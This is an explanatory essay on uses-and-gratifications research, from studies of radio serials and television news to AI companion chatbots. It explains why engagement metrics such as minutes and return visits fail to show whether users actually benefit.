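# Gratifications sought and gratifications obtained: what engagement metrics for AI companions and chatbots show about user benefit

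## What people seek from a medium, what they get, and what engagement metrics count

Uses and gratifications research is a branch of communication research that studies why people choose particular media and what rewards they get from them. Researchers eventually distinguished gratifications sought (GS), the rewards people say they want from a medium, such as feeling less lonely, from gratifications obtained (GO), the rewards they say it gives them. They developed the distinction for radio and television, but it also applies to AI companions, which are chatbots that people use, or companies design, for friendship, romance or emotional support. Companies can count minutes, messages and return visits precisely, but these counts don't measure whether users are better off. Researchers who studied radio listeners earlier ran into much the same difficulty.

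### Radio serials and the first gratification studies

Researchers usually trace the field to studies of soap operas. In *On Borrowed Experience* (1941), the psychologist Herta Herzog reported on interviews with 100 women in Greater New York who followed daytime radio serials, fifteen-minute dramas that ran every weekday. Each woman followed at least two serials regularly, and the average was 6.6. Herzog sorted what they got from listening into emotional release, a way of imagining their own lives as more eventful, and advice on how to behave.

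Listeners also mentioned company. One woman followed only two programmes, which she said "help keep her company" while her family was out. Another, a maid with no friends or relatives, listened to twenty-two a day and did not know what to do with herself on Sundays, when there were none. Herzog drew up a questionnaire after the first interviews, and the first reason it listed for listening was to have company when nobody else was around.

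Herzog questioned the women's reports. She thought the crying and laughing made them feel better only as long as the story lasted, and she wondered whether it would leave them more frustrated later. Most of the women volunteered that they had learned something from the serials, but when the interviewers asked whether any story had ever guided them through a specific problem or in their dealings with others, only a third said yes.

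Herzog's 1944 chapter in *Radio Research 1942-1943* reported a larger survey, which had asked some 2,500 serial listeners in Iowa whether the programmes helped them deal with everyday problems. 41% said yes and 28% said no, while the rest had not thought about it, did not know or would not answer. The share who said yes rose with the number of serials followed, from 32% among women who followed one to 50% among those who followed six or more.

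That gradient doesn't prove that more listening does more good. Herzog found it unsurprising because one would expect ardent listeners to credit the serials with good effects. Worry might also explain it. At every level of education, women who thought they worried more than others were more likely to report help (52% against 44% among those who had only been to grammar school). If the worriers also listened more, listening and reported help would rise together even if the serials changed nothing.

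Herzog used about 150 case studies from New York and Pittsburgh to find out what "help" meant. One listener had learned from a serial that it is dangerous to diet without a doctor, so she saw one, then put off the diet until the following week. Another valued advice on how to keep children from squandering a fortune, though she had no prospect of having one. These women did get something from listening, and they said so sincerely. Herzog doubted whether it improved how they handled their own problems, but she had no measurement that could settle the question.

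The same chapter gives evidence against the assumption that isolated people are more likely to seek company from a medium. Herzog had speculated that isolated women would listen more, but by the measures available they did not. In one Ohio county, 46% of listeners and 47% of non-listeners belonged to clubs or similar organisations, and in Iowa the two groups went to church affairs and social gatherings about equally often. Attendance is a crude measure of loneliness, and Herzog allowed that social ties might mean something different to the two groups.

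### The active audience

Three decades later, Katz, Blumler and Gurevitch reviewed these early studies and found that they had not produced a theory. Researchers had collected listeners' own statements, sorted them under labels and mostly ignored how common each one was. They had not traced the gratifications back to the needs behind them, or asked how the gratifications related to each other.

In 1974 the same three scholars set out five assumptions for doing better, which Montgomery College's *Uses and Gratifications Theory*, a textbook chapter, quotes at length:

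- Audience members are active. Much of their media use has a goal, and they come to it with expectations about what a given kind of content offers.
- The initiative in connecting a need to a medium lies with the audience member, which limits how far anyone can theorise about direct effects of content on attitudes and behaviour.
- Media compete with other ways of meeting the same needs.
- People know their own interests and motives well enough to report them, or at least to recognise them when a researcher puts them in familiar words.
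- Researchers should suspend value judgements about the cultural significance of media while they explore what audiences want.

This is what "active audience" means. It was a reasonable correction, it seems, to an older picture in which media injected messages into a passive public. But the assumption about self-report makes people's own statements the main data, and because judgement is suspended, a researcher could follow the programme faithfully without ever asking whether the audience was better off. The three scholars did leave a place for that question in the sequence they wanted researchers to study, which runs from the origins of needs, through expectations and exposure, to gratification, and then to other consequences, "perhaps mostly unintended ones".

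Critics have mostly questioned the idea that audiences actively choose media. Montgomery College reports that the media scholar Denis McQuail thought circumstance drives much media use and that the motives behind it are weak. According to a guide from Aberystwyth University, some people have media forced on them, and researchers who insist that people always find some gratification may grow complacent about what the media offer. The concern about complacency applies easily to chatbots, since nearly any product with regular users will have some who can name something they get from it.

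### Why researchers separated sought from obtained

The early studies also relied on circular reasoning. Researchers asked people what they got from a medium and then used the answers to explain why people used it. Peters, Rickes and colleagues (2006) restate the objection in *Explaining and analyzing audiences*: use leads to gratifications, and the desire for those gratifications is supposed to be the reason for the use. If a woman said that serials gave her a chance to cry, the researcher would conclude that she listened in order to cry. No answer could have counted against this kind of explanation, because any reward she named would have become her motive.

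In 1974, Bradley Greenberg was among the first to avoid circular explanations of media use by treating gratifications sought and gratifications obtained as two concepts. Karl Erik Rosengren drew a similar line the same year, under the names "motives" and "evaluation". Measuring the two separately makes it possible to find that an explanation is wrong, because a person may seek company and not find it, or come for the news but stay for the jokes. The gap between the two can also help explain a change in behaviour, since someone who keeps getting less than they sought has a reason to switch. Five years later, Palmgreen and Rayburn (1979), in *Uses and Gratifications and Exposure To Public Television*, still called the failure to distinguish them a consistent problem in the field.

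Researchers may not be able to measure gratifications sought separately from gratifications obtained. Peters and colleagues cite a 1977 paper in which Lometti, Reeves and Bybee suggested this, and in the best-known television study, from 1980, each gratification sought correlated moderately or strongly with its obtained counterpart. One difficulty is that a regular user's answer to "what do you want from this?" already draws on what the product has given them before. To get a clean measure of what people seek, researchers would have to ask them before they have much experience of the product, which surveys of existing users cannot do.

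### Four quantities, and one user

Splitting the reward in two repaired the explanation of use. Judging whether a product does its users any good takes two further quantities, so there are four to keep apart:

- What the person seeks (GS). A researcher learns this by asking, preferably before the person starts.
- How much the person uses the product. An engagement metric is a count of this behaviour, such as minutes, turns, sessions or return visits. The company's servers log it without anyone having to ask the user anything.
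- What the person says they obtained (GO). This also comes from asking, during or after use.
- Benefit, the change in the person's life measured against not using the product, or against using an alternative. Neither a log nor a single survey question supplies this, because it depends on a comparison with something that did not happen.

An engagement metric records only use. Anyone who also treats it as evidence of gratifications sought, gratifications obtained and user benefit is assuming that people came for what the company thinks they came for, that they stayed because they got it, and that getting it did them good.

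Gratifications obtained (GO) come closer to measuring benefit, but they are still self-reported. *On the Use of the Mass Media for Important Things* (Katz, Gurevitch and Haas, 1973) ranked media by how well people thought they served different needs, and books came out best for "knowing oneself". This is good evidence that people regard books that way, but weak evidence that readers know themselves better than they would have without the books.

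Dora, an invented user, lives alone and downloads a companion app to feel less lonely in the evenings, which is her gratification sought (GS). She uses it for an hour every night for a month, so the company's log records thirty sessions and thirty hours. On the last night, she answers yes to a pop-up question about whether the app helps with loneliness, and that relief is her gratification obtained (GO). Her answer is accurate, because she feels less lonely during the hour on the app than in the hour before it.

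Now suppose a researcher also measured Dora's loneliness, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is lonelier, and found 60 at the start of the month and 50 at the end. That looks like a benefit of ten points. But the definition compares her with a Dora who never downloaded the app:

benefit = loneliness without the app − loneliness with the app

If she would have ended the month at 58 without the app, its benefit was eight points. But people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and some recover anyway, so she might have reached 50 without it, in which case the benefit was zero. Or the empty evenings might have pushed her to call her sister and join a choir, and she would have got down to 42. In that case the app left her eight points worse off, even though she thanked it for its help. The log would show thirty hours in all three cases, and her answer to the pop-up could easily be the same.

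The before-and-after figure can also understate the app's benefit. If Dora had lost a close friend that month, her loneliness score might have risen from 60 to 65 with the app and to 75 without it, so the app would have helped her even though her score got worse. If the app had worked so well that she made friends in the second week and stopped using it, the company would have recorded her as a lost user.

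What counts as "without the app" is partly a choice. The product passes more easily if Dora's hour is compared with an hour of doing nothing than with a phone call, a book or a chatbot that does less to prolong the conversation. Katz, Blumler and Gurevitch had already assumed that media compete with other ways of meeting a need, and the fair comparison depends on which of those alternatives are available. For someone housebound with nobody to ring, it may be an hour of doing nothing.

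### How many people use AI for company

Some AI products, such as Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI, are built to be companions. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are sold mainly as assistants for writing, answering questions and work, but many people use them as confidants.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of people using popular companion services in the hundreds of millions and cites reports of AI companionship among as many as 70% of American teenagers. Such totals don't distinguish someone who tried a companion once out of curiosity from someone like Dora.

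Their own survey is more useful because it separates people by frequency. Among 2,028 British adults recruited to match the census, 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The participants had signed up for a month-long study of talking to AI, so the true national figures may be somewhat lower. Still, the survey suggests that occasional use is common and that a daily habit like Dora's is much less so.

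Of the people in the survey who had turned to AI for company, 68% used a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT, and 5% used AI designed for companionship. The odds of turning to AI for company fell by about 2% with each year of age, or by a little under half over thirty years. People who used AI heavily for other things were eleven times as likely to have done so.

The two kinds of product are also growing more alike. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning warmth, claims of feelings or experiences, and invitations to form a personal bond. Another AI model scored this behaviour on a ten-point scale, and the average rose by almost a point a year.

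## What the television studies found about sought and obtained gratifications

Once researchers distinguished gratifications sought (GS) from gratifications obtained (GO), they could ask people about both and see how much the answers differed. Much of the early evidence comes from studies of American television by Philip Palmgreen, J. D. Rayburn and Lawrence Wenner. Between 1979 and 1985, they compared GS and GO scores by subtracting one from the other and by correlating them. Both methods can mislead, and a company that surveyed its chatbot users today would run into the same problems.

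### Public television

In their 1979 study, Palmgreen and Rayburn compared viewers and nonviewers of public television, the non-commercial stations that compete with the American networks. For each reward, such as relaxing, learning about things, passing the time or having company, they asked how much the person looked to television for it and how much of it public television supplied. Nonviewers could only say what they expected from public television, so their "obtained" scores are forecasts.

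Palmgreen and Rayburn reasoned that people would watch public television if it came close to what they wanted. To measure closeness, they subtracted one answer from the other on each item, ignored whether the result was positive or negative, and took the average:

gap = (|GS₁ − GO₁| + |GS₂ − GO₂| + … + |GSₙ − GOₙ|) ÷ n

Here n is the number of pairs. Someone whose answers matched on every pair would have a gap of zero.

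Because the formula takes an average, it can hide which reward is missing. A viewer could get as much relaxation and entertainment as she wanted from public television, but far less company than she wanted, and still have a small average gap. This may not matter much for a television channel, which people watch for many reasons, but it matters more for a companion app, which mainly offers company.

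The formula also ignores direction, so a surplus counts the same as an equal shortfall. Suppose two people both rate their wish for company at 4, and one rates the company they got at 2 while the other rates it at 6. Both have a gap of 2, although one got less than they wanted and the other got more.

Later researchers have sometimes read the 1979 study as if its formula distinguished between people getting more than they sought and getting less. Shahab, Ghazali and Mohtar (2022), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Future Research Agenda for the Gratification Discrepancies*, cite it for the idea that a medium should give people more than they sought, and that doing so leads to adoption, frequent use and greater dependency. That may be true, but the formula can't test it because it treats a surplus and a shortfall alike. The review also lists dependency as a benefit. Dependency is fairly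 harmless in the case of a television channel, but it is one of the outcomes that most needs checking in a companion app.

Even if viewers have smaller gaps than nonviewers, a single survey can't show whether the match or the viewing came first. People may watch public television because it suits them. They may also adjust what they want from television after years of watching it, which would shrink the gap without any improvement in the programmes.

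### Television news

A year later, Palmgreen and Rayburn, now working with Wenner, compared what people sought from television news with what they said they got from the most popular news programmes (*Relations between gratifications sought and obtained*, 1980). Their news scales have fifteen items for gratifications sought and fifteen for gratifications obtained. The items cover five kinds of gratification: general information, help in making decisions, entertainment, material for conversation, and parasocial interaction, which is the feeling of knowing somebody on the screen.

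Each gratification sought correlated moderately or strongly with the same gratification obtained, as a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reports. For example, people who sought more entertainment from the news than others did also tended to say they got more of it. Correlations between mismatched pairs, such as entertainment sought and information obtained, were generally much lower.

The 1980 study did not find sought and obtained gratifications to be "weakly correlated." That misreading may come from the pairs that combine a sought gratification with a different obtained one, which make up 210 of the 225 pairs between the two fifteen-item scales.

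The low correlations between unmatched pairs make the high correlations between matched pairs more believable. Some people give high ratings to every item, and this habit alone would produce a correlation between gratifications sought and obtained, but it would do so about equally for every pair. Since the matched pairs correlated more strongly than the others, respondents must have been telling the gratifications apart to some extent.

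So the study doesn't support the view that people use media without getting what they seek. But it is weaker evidence that they do get it than it may look, because the questions about gratifications obtained concerned the programme that each person watched most. People who had tried a programme, disliked it and moved on were by then rating a different one, which would push the correlation up. A survey of a chatbot's current users has the same bias in a stronger form, because it leaves out those who gave up on chatbots altogether.

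### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether people who score higher than others on one question also score higher on another. It does not reflect how high either set of answers is overall. Two invented groups, rating on a scale from 1 to 7, show how much this matters.

| Group | Sought | Obtained | Correlation | Average of obtained minus sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
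| Five people who all fall short | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | −2 |
| Three people who all get more than they sought | 2, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 6 | 0 | +3.3 |

In the group of five, everyone gets two points less than they wanted, but the correlation between what they wanted and what they got is perfect because those who wanted more also got more. A companion app could disappoint all its users in this way, and its maker could still truthfully report that what users get correlates with what they seek. In the group of three, everyone gets far more than they wanted, but the correlation is zero because they all rate the medium near the top of the scale, whatever they wanted from it.

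The strong 1980 correlations are therefore compatible with an audience that was broadly content or with one that was broadly let down. A weak correlation would not have shown that viewers were losing out either. To tell whether viewers got what they sought, researchers need to compare levels of gratifications sought and obtained as well as rankings.

*Gratifications sought and obtained in program dependency* (Wenner, 1982) examined the network evening news and the weekly magazine programme *60 Minutes*. According to the summary from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the level of a gratification that evening news viewers obtained could differ from the level they sought. This is consistent with the 1980 result, because answers about gratifications sought and obtained can be correlated and still differ in level.

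Wenner also examined dependency, or how much viewers relied on a particular programme, and took into account habit, a rival explanation for why people keep watching. Reliance is a more demanding measure than minutes watched, but it doesn't measure benefit. A person can rely on a programme because it serves them well or because they have stopped looking for anything else.

In 1981 Palmgreen, Wenner and Rayburn found that they could predict which news programme people chose only by comparing what people thought they got from their favourite with what they thought the competing programmes offered. What people sought from television news in general usually made no difference, presumably because the audiences of competing programmes wanted much the same things. How much people got from their favourite programme, taken alone, didn't predict their choice either. The perceived difference between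 programmes was at least as closely tied to viewing as opinions of the presenters, the format or the quality of the news, although in some cases those opinions mattered more.

That result gives engagement metrics some support. When people know several similar options reasonably well, their choice is evidence of which one they believe serves them best. It is weaker evidence that the chosen option is any good. Someone who picks the least dull of three news programmes will look like a loyal viewer, but might have been better off not watching television at all.

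### How beliefs and values enter

A bare comparison of sought and obtained doesn't explain why people seek a gratification from one medium and not from another. For this, Palmgreen and Rayburn borrowed the expectancy-value model from research on attitudes. In this model, people seek a gratification from a medium according to how strongly they believe the medium offers it (b, for belief) and how much they value it (e, for evaluation):

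GS = b × e

Because beliefs and values are multiplied, a high score on one cannot make up for a zero on the other. A person may be certain that public television is full of opera, but they will not watch it for that reason if they place no value on opera. Another person may value company above everything but never look for it on television because they don't believe television provides it. Researchers still ask people directly what they seek, then check whether beliefs and values predict the answer.

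The model also includes a feedback loop. People's beliefs and values lead them to seek gratifications by using a medium, and what they obtain changes their beliefs about it. A viewer who finds a programme dull, for example, expects less from it next time.

Some evidence supports parts of this loop. When Palmgreen and Rayburn tested it in the mid-1980s, gratifications obtained were closely related to beliefs about what the medium offered, but not to how much people valued those things. This makes sense because an opera broadcast contains the same amount of opera whether or not the viewer likes it. The first result was also somewhat easy to get, since "This programme is entertaining" and "I am entertained by this programme" are nearly the same statement, and we would expect people to answer them similarly.

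Later research extended the model to the internet. *An Examination of Motivations for Using the Internet*, which used data from students at a university with a campus-wide network, found that beliefs about the Web predicted what the students sought from it, and that what they sought predicted what they obtained. Entertainment, keeping up with events and passing time also predicted visits to websites. The study used path analysis, which estimates how strongly variables are connected in an order the researcher assumes. This method can show that the data fit the order from seeking to obtaining, but it is less able to rule out the reverse, in which people come to seek what they have been getting.

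Under the model, the reverse must also happen, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the gap as a warning sign. Suppose Dora, the invented companion-app user, at first hoped for something like a friend and rated her wish for company at 6, but got only 4. After a year she no longer expects a friend. She wants a pleasant hour before bed, rates her wish at 4 and still gets 4. Her gap has closed although the app is no better, and a survey at the end of the year would show her getting exactly what she seeks.

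### Which formula predicts satisfaction

By the mid-1980s, researchers had several ways to turn these ratings into a single score. A 1985 study by Palmgreen and Rayburn compared how well each score predicted satisfaction with television news. Satisfaction here means a person's overall rating of how well a medium gives them what they seek.

An invented viewer who watches the news for information and company shows how the formulas differ. She cares a lot about being informed (e = 3) and believes that the programme does this well (b = 4). She scores 5 for seeking information and 4 for getting it. She cares less about company (e = 1) and believes that the programme offers some (b = 3). She scores 2 for seeking company and 4 for getting it. In the table, Σ means the sum over her two reasons, and "abs" means ignoring any minus sign.

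| Model | Formula | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| Gratifications obtained | Σ GO | 8 |
| Gratifications obtained, weighted by value | Σ (e × GO) | 16 |
| Expectancy-value | Σ (b × e) | 15 |
| Absolute discrepancy | Σ abs(GS − GO) | 3 |
| Simple discrepancy | Σ (GO − GS) | +1 |
| Discrepancy weighted by value | Σ (e × (GO − GS)) | −1 |

Her last two scores have opposite signs. Simple subtraction puts her ahead because the unexpected company outweighs the missing information, but weighting by her values puts her behind because she got too little of what she cares about. The weighted discrepancy seems to capture best what being satisfied or dissatisfied means, so one might well have expected it to perform best before the results came in.

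Shahab and colleagues report that weighting by value did not consistently improve either score, and that the expectancy-value and absolute discrepancy models performed poorly. They also list in the comparison two formulas that add the sought and obtained ratings instead of subtracting one from the other.

The textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, following McQuail, says that people are likely to feel high satisfaction and appreciation when they obtain noticeably more than they seek. The absolute score misses this because it counts a surplus as a mismatch. The simple discrepancy does distinguish a surplus from a shortfall, but it may still predict satisfaction less well than the total of what people obtained.

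This could happen for two reasons. First, when people say how much entertainment a programme gives them, they may already be judging it against what they wanted, so subtracting the "sought" answer repeats the comparison. Second, people who seek a lot from the news may simply be keen on it, and keen people tend to be satisfied. Subtracting what they seek then removes part of what predicts their satisfaction.

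The second effect can be large. Suppose that gratifications obtained correlate at .5 with satisfaction, gratifications sought correlate at .3 with satisfaction, and the two correlate at .5 with each other. If both sets of ratings are equally spread out, then:

correlation of (GO − GS) with satisfaction = (.5 − .3) ÷ √(2 × (1 − .5)) = .2

So a discrepancy score can look nearly useless even when obtained gratifications predict satisfaction well.

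These comparisons are also weak because the same people rate both their gratifications and their satisfaction. Viewers who are in a generous mood or like the presenter will probably give higher marks on everything. Satisfied viewers also may not know any more about the news than dissatisfied ones.

### Why a difference between two answers is so noisy

There is also a statistical reason to expect discrepancy scores to do badly. People's answers to the same survey question vary from one time to the next. Researchers measure this by asking the same people again later and correlating the two sets of answers, which gives the question's retest reliability. A reliability of 1 would mean that everyone keeps their place relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the answers are pure noise.

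Take a retest reliability of .65 for a question about something sought and .70 for its partner about the same thing obtained, with a correlation of .50 between them. Noise in either answer weakens the correlation, so the underlying relationship is stronger than it looks. The standard correction is to divide by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

corrected correlation = .50 ÷ √(.65 × .70) ≈ .74

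This is one more reason not to call the relationship weak. But the same noise does much more damage to a difference. When two answers go up and down together, subtracting one from the other cancels much of what they share, and what they share is mostly real. The noise in each answer is independent, so it doesn't cancel. For two questions with equally spread answers, the reliability of the difference is:

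reliability of (GO − GS) = (average reliability − correlation) ÷ (1 − correlation) = (.675 − .50) ÷ (1 − .50) = .35

Only about a third of the variation between people in the size of the gap is real, and the rest is noise. If Dora's gap for company is one point worse than the average user's, the best guess is that it would be only about a third of a point worse if somebody asked her again. The gap becomes less reliable as the correlation between sought and obtained scores rises, and at a correlation of .60 its reliability is only about .19.

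Falling short may matter a good deal to people even though discrepancy scores did poorly in the 1985 comparison, because such scores can be too unreliable to show it. If a real shortfall correlated at .5 with satisfaction, a discrepancy score with a reliability of .35 would show a correlation of only about .3.

Using more items can improve reliability, depending on how closely the items are related. In a survey with eleven pairs of questions, the average difference would have a reliability of about .86 if all eleven differences reflected a single underlying gap between the person and the medium, but it would be no more reliable than a single item if they reflected eleven unrelated gaps. Getting less company than one wanted and getting more opera than one wanted don't seem to reflect the same gap, so the actual reliability is probably somewhere in between.

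The average gap between gratifications sought and obtained is much more reliable than one person's gap, because random errors in both directions mostly cancel out over a few hundred respondents. This holds only if positive and negative gaps keep their signs when they are averaged. A business could use the same method to learn that its users as a group get less companionship than they want, but it could not safely use a single pair of questions to identify which users those are.

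When researchers ignore whether each gap is positive or negative, measurement errors no longer cancel out in the average. Suppose that nobody in a survey had a real gap, that the ratings were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and that the reliabilities were again .65 and .70. The average absolute gap would still be about 0.64 points. Part of any gap calculated with the 1979 formula is therefore likely to be measurement error. This error could also make nonviewers look worse matched to public television than they are. They were guessing about stations they did not watch, and if guesses are less consistent than memories, their measured gap would be larger even if public television suited them as well as it suited viewers.

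A different distortion affects the people who want the most. If sought and obtained ratings have the same average and spread and correlate at .50, someone who seeks company at two points above the average is predicted to obtain it at only one point above. This person will seem to have a one-point shortfall, while someone who seeks very little company will seem to have a surplus. The limits of the scale add to this, because someone who gives the top rating of 7 for company sought cannot give a higher rating for company obtained.

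Lonely people who turn to a companion app will often be those who seek the most company from it. A larger gap between the company they seek and the company they get could mean that the app serves them worse, or it could be what any survey with imperfectly correlated answers would produce. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher needs a comparison group of people who want company just as much but look for it elsewhere. Subtracting one rating from the other isn't enough, and later statistical designs keep the two ratings as separate variables instead.

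### Whether the two can be told apart at all

All of this assumes that people can report what they seek separately from what they get, which Lometti, Reeves and Bybee had doubted in 1977. If they were right, the two sets of questions measure the same thing.

The reliability figures of .65 and .70 offer a way to check this objection. If gratifications sought and obtained were the same thing, measurement error would reduce the expected correlation between the two measures to √(.65 × .70), or about .67. An observed correlation of .50 is below this ceiling, which leaves room for a real difference between the two. At .60, the correlation corrected for measurement error is about .89, which leaves little room. The objection could therefore be mostly right about some gratifications and mostly wrong about others. Stronger correlations in a study like the one from 1980 give it more support.

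A related worry was that people might seek gratifications in broad terms, such as company or being well informed, but obtain them in narrow ones, such as a presenter's jokes or tonight's report on the election. Paired questions would then use the same words for two different kinds of thing, and the difference between the answers would mean very little. Palmgreen and Rayburn found evidence against this in their mid-1980s work on the expectancy-value model. When they measured sought and obtained gratifications at the same level of abstraction, the obtained ones still followed people's beliefs about the medium rather than the value people placed on what it offered, as the model predicted.

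The best evidence that gratifications sought and obtained are distinct is that they don't predict people's choices equally well. In the 1981 study of news programmes, what people sought from television news usually didn't predict which programme they chose, while differences in what they thought they could get from each programme predicted it well.

This answers the strongest form of the objection, but a particular survey may still fail to measure sought and obtained gratifications separately. Matching the wording of the questions makes the answers comparable, but it also encourages people to be consistent. Someone who has just said that she watches the news to relax may feel slightly foolish saying a minute later that it doesn't relax her. Others may notice the contrast between the questions and exaggerate it in their answers. Researchers who ask both questions in one sitting have no good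 way to tell how many people did either.

### Four decades of the same method

Shahab and colleagues searched for studies published between 1979 and 2020 that measured the discrepancy between gratifications sought and obtained. They screened 4,184 articles and included 23. Despite the problems described above, the most popular method was still to subtract sought from obtained and use the result as a predictor. The main alternative treats what people seek as leading, through an intervening variable, to what they obtain, and then to their attitudes and intentions.

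This literature is small and narrow. Of the 23 studies that Shahab and colleagues reviewed, 18 used American data, 15 covered television, and only 10 appeared after 1999. Shahab and colleagues list chatbots among the technologies that researchers had barely studied in this way. Their search required all three key terms, so they will have missed studies of sought and obtained gratifications that don't mention discrepancies. Many people have also started using chatbots since the search ended.

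The outcomes examined in the 23 studies included satisfaction, the choice between channels, how often people watched, dependency on a programme, repeated use of Facebook and the intention to visit an online newspaper again. The reviewers thought that consumer researchers had neglected some outcomes, and they wanted loyalty and decision-making added. None of the outcomes they list is a measured change in the user's life.

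## Why people keep using something that satisfies them less

The expectancy-value model assumes that people learn from experience. If they do, they should stop using a medium that disappoints them, and someone who still opens an app every night after a year must be getting something from it. This reasoning relies on revealed preference, the inference that people want, or benefit from, what they choose.

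### The case for trusting behaviour

The argument is worth taking seriously because it avoids several problems with surveys. Dora, the invented user of a companion app, knows things about her evenings that no researcher will think to ask about. When she spends an hour on the app each night, she is comparing it with other ways to use that hour, which she doesn't have to do when she answers a pop-up question. After a month she has made that choice thirty times, so she isn't acting on a first impression, and she could delete the app in seconds.

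Falling satisfaction is also consistent with the argument. Dora may enjoy the app less than she did in the first week and still have nothing better to do at nine o'clock. Her continued use would then show that the app beats her other options.

People also tend to ignore products that give them nothing, even free ones. In 2004, a Dutch phone plan for university staff and students included a megabyte of free mobile data a month. Peters and colleagues surveyed its subscribers, and only 123 of the 474 who answered used mobile data. Respondents didn't seem to need it, since they already had email and the internet on their computers.

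Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, criticise revealed preference but first work out a case in which it holds. Suppose a person asks herself after each post or video whether she still wants more, and leaves as soon as she doesn't. If the content gets better at holding her considered interest, she stays longer and gains more, so a platform that aims for longer sessions also makes her happier.

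All of this assumes that she does ask.

### Use without a decision

A person who opens an app because it is nine o'clock and the phone is in her hand may not have made a deliberate choice. Newell (2003) points out in *The Role of Habit in the Selection of Electronic Media* that gratification research treats media use as the result of intentional choice. The research therefore had trouble with such cases.

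Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, quote an old example of habit from a psychologist who was trying not to smoke. He was telling a visitor that the apple he had just eaten was a splendid way to avoid a cigarette when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking one. He was so used to smoking after eating that he had lit the cigarette while his attention was on the conversation.

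In 2001, LaRose, Mastro and Eastin tried to explain internet use with social cognitive theory, the psychologist Albert Bandura's account of how people learn from consequences and regulate their own behaviour. They reinterpreted internet addiction as deficient self-regulation, a state in which conscious self-control is weaker than usual. Their model explained 60% of the variance in how much 171 college students used the internet, while earlier gratification studies had explained little. But that figure is for the whole model, which also included the outcomes students expected and their confidence in using the internet.

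LaRose and Eastin's 2004 model included habit and deficient self-regulation as separate causes of use. Someone acting out of habit has stopped paying attention to what she is doing, while someone with deficient self-regulation may notice but fails to judge the behaviour against her own standards or to act on that judgement. Peters and colleagues retested the model on 179 visitors to two German websites used mainly by academics and students. The first three rows of the table show how strongly each factor predicted use when the others were held constant, on a scale where 0 means not at all.

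| | LaRose and Eastin, 2004 | German replication |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rewards | .43 | .23 |
| Habit | .26 | .27 |
| Confidence in using the internet | .15 | .16 |
| Variance in use explained | 42% | 19% |

Part of the drop from 42% to 19% comes from how the studies scaled hours of use. LaRose and Eastin used a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of a few very heavy users. When Peters and colleagues did the same, their figure rose to 32%. They preferred the untransformed hours because the logarithm can exaggerate small differences among light users.

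The result for habit was almost the same in Germany as in the original study, while the one for expected rewards fell by nearly half. Expected rewards still predicted use about as well as habit did in Germany, and better than habit in the original study. Habit therefore explains some use that expected rewards don't, but it doesn't replace them as an explanation. When Peters and colleagues left habit out, they overestimated the importance of expected rewards (.31, compared with .23 when habit was included).

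In the German data, deficient self-regulation had almost no direct connection with use (−.08), although it strongly predicted habit (.61). Peters and colleagues suspected that their questions were partly to blame, because they had replaced the original ones after people in a pilot found those too negative to answer properly. People who went online to relieve boredom or stress also reported much more trouble controlling their use (.66), but a single survey can't show which came first.

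Habits usually start with something rewarding, so a habit is evidence that the product was once worth using, but weaker evidence that it still is. Habit also makes gratifications sought harder to measure. Peters and colleagues argue that people become less conscious of the outcomes they expect as a habit strengthens. A habitual user who is asked in a survey what she seeks may therefore make up an answer on the spot.

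### Wanting more without liking it more

A second mechanism applies even to people who pay full attention. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish wanting, the drive to seek an experience, from liking, the pleasure it gives. In 1993 they proposed that repeated drug use can make some people's brains overreact to anything associated with the drug, so that these people want the drug more and more while liking it no more than before.

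The first evidence came from rats. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes, much as human babies do, so researchers can use this reaction to observe liking. Berridge and colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the reward areas of rats' brains. The rats never again ate or drank on their own, but they still licked their lips as usual when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. When researchers instead stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food more eagerly but showed no extra pleasure in it.

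Studies of people also suggest that wanting can change without liking. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward but not how much they like it. Some medications for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, in some cases compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. Without medication, Parkinson's patients are less prone to such problems than other people. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

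That last result suggests that asking users whether they enjoy a product could miss a problem. In the theory, wanting outgrows pleasure, but pleasure doesn't have to fall, so a person in trouble could give the same high rating every year.

People can even want something without noticing that they want it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press either of two buttons, one for a very low dose of cocaine and the other for salt water. They insisted that both were worthless and that they were pressing them equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Their behaviour revealed a preference they could not report, as the revealed-preference argument would expect, but it did not show that they benefited, because the dose was too low for them to feel anything.

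It is much less clear how far this extends to everyday media. Robinson and Berridge devised the theory for drugs, and even there they apply it only to a vulnerable minority. They now think it also fits some people with behavioural addictions, because the brains of compulsive gamblers and some binge eaters overreact similarly to relevant cues. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, treats such cases as exceptions that mostly involve illness or artificial interference with dopamine. Normally, people want things roughly in proportion to how rewarding they are.

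Wadsley and Ihssen (2022), in *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, looked for the split in ordinary social media use. They asked 411 people aged 18 to 30 how much they enjoyed social media and how strongly they felt urges to use it. The two scores correlated only moderately, at .38. The next table shows how well each score predicted three outcomes when both were in the analysis.

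| Outcome | Liking | Wanting |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per day | .17 | .16 |
| How often they checked | .10 | .39 |
| Signs of problematic use | .09 | .38 |

Liking and wanting were about equally related to time spent, but together they explained only about 7% of the differences in hours. Checking was related mainly to wanting. *The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives* also found that time spent and checking were related to distinctly different motives. Engagement metrics are therefore not interchangeable, and a company that switched its target from minutes to return visits might end up measuring urges more than enjoyment.

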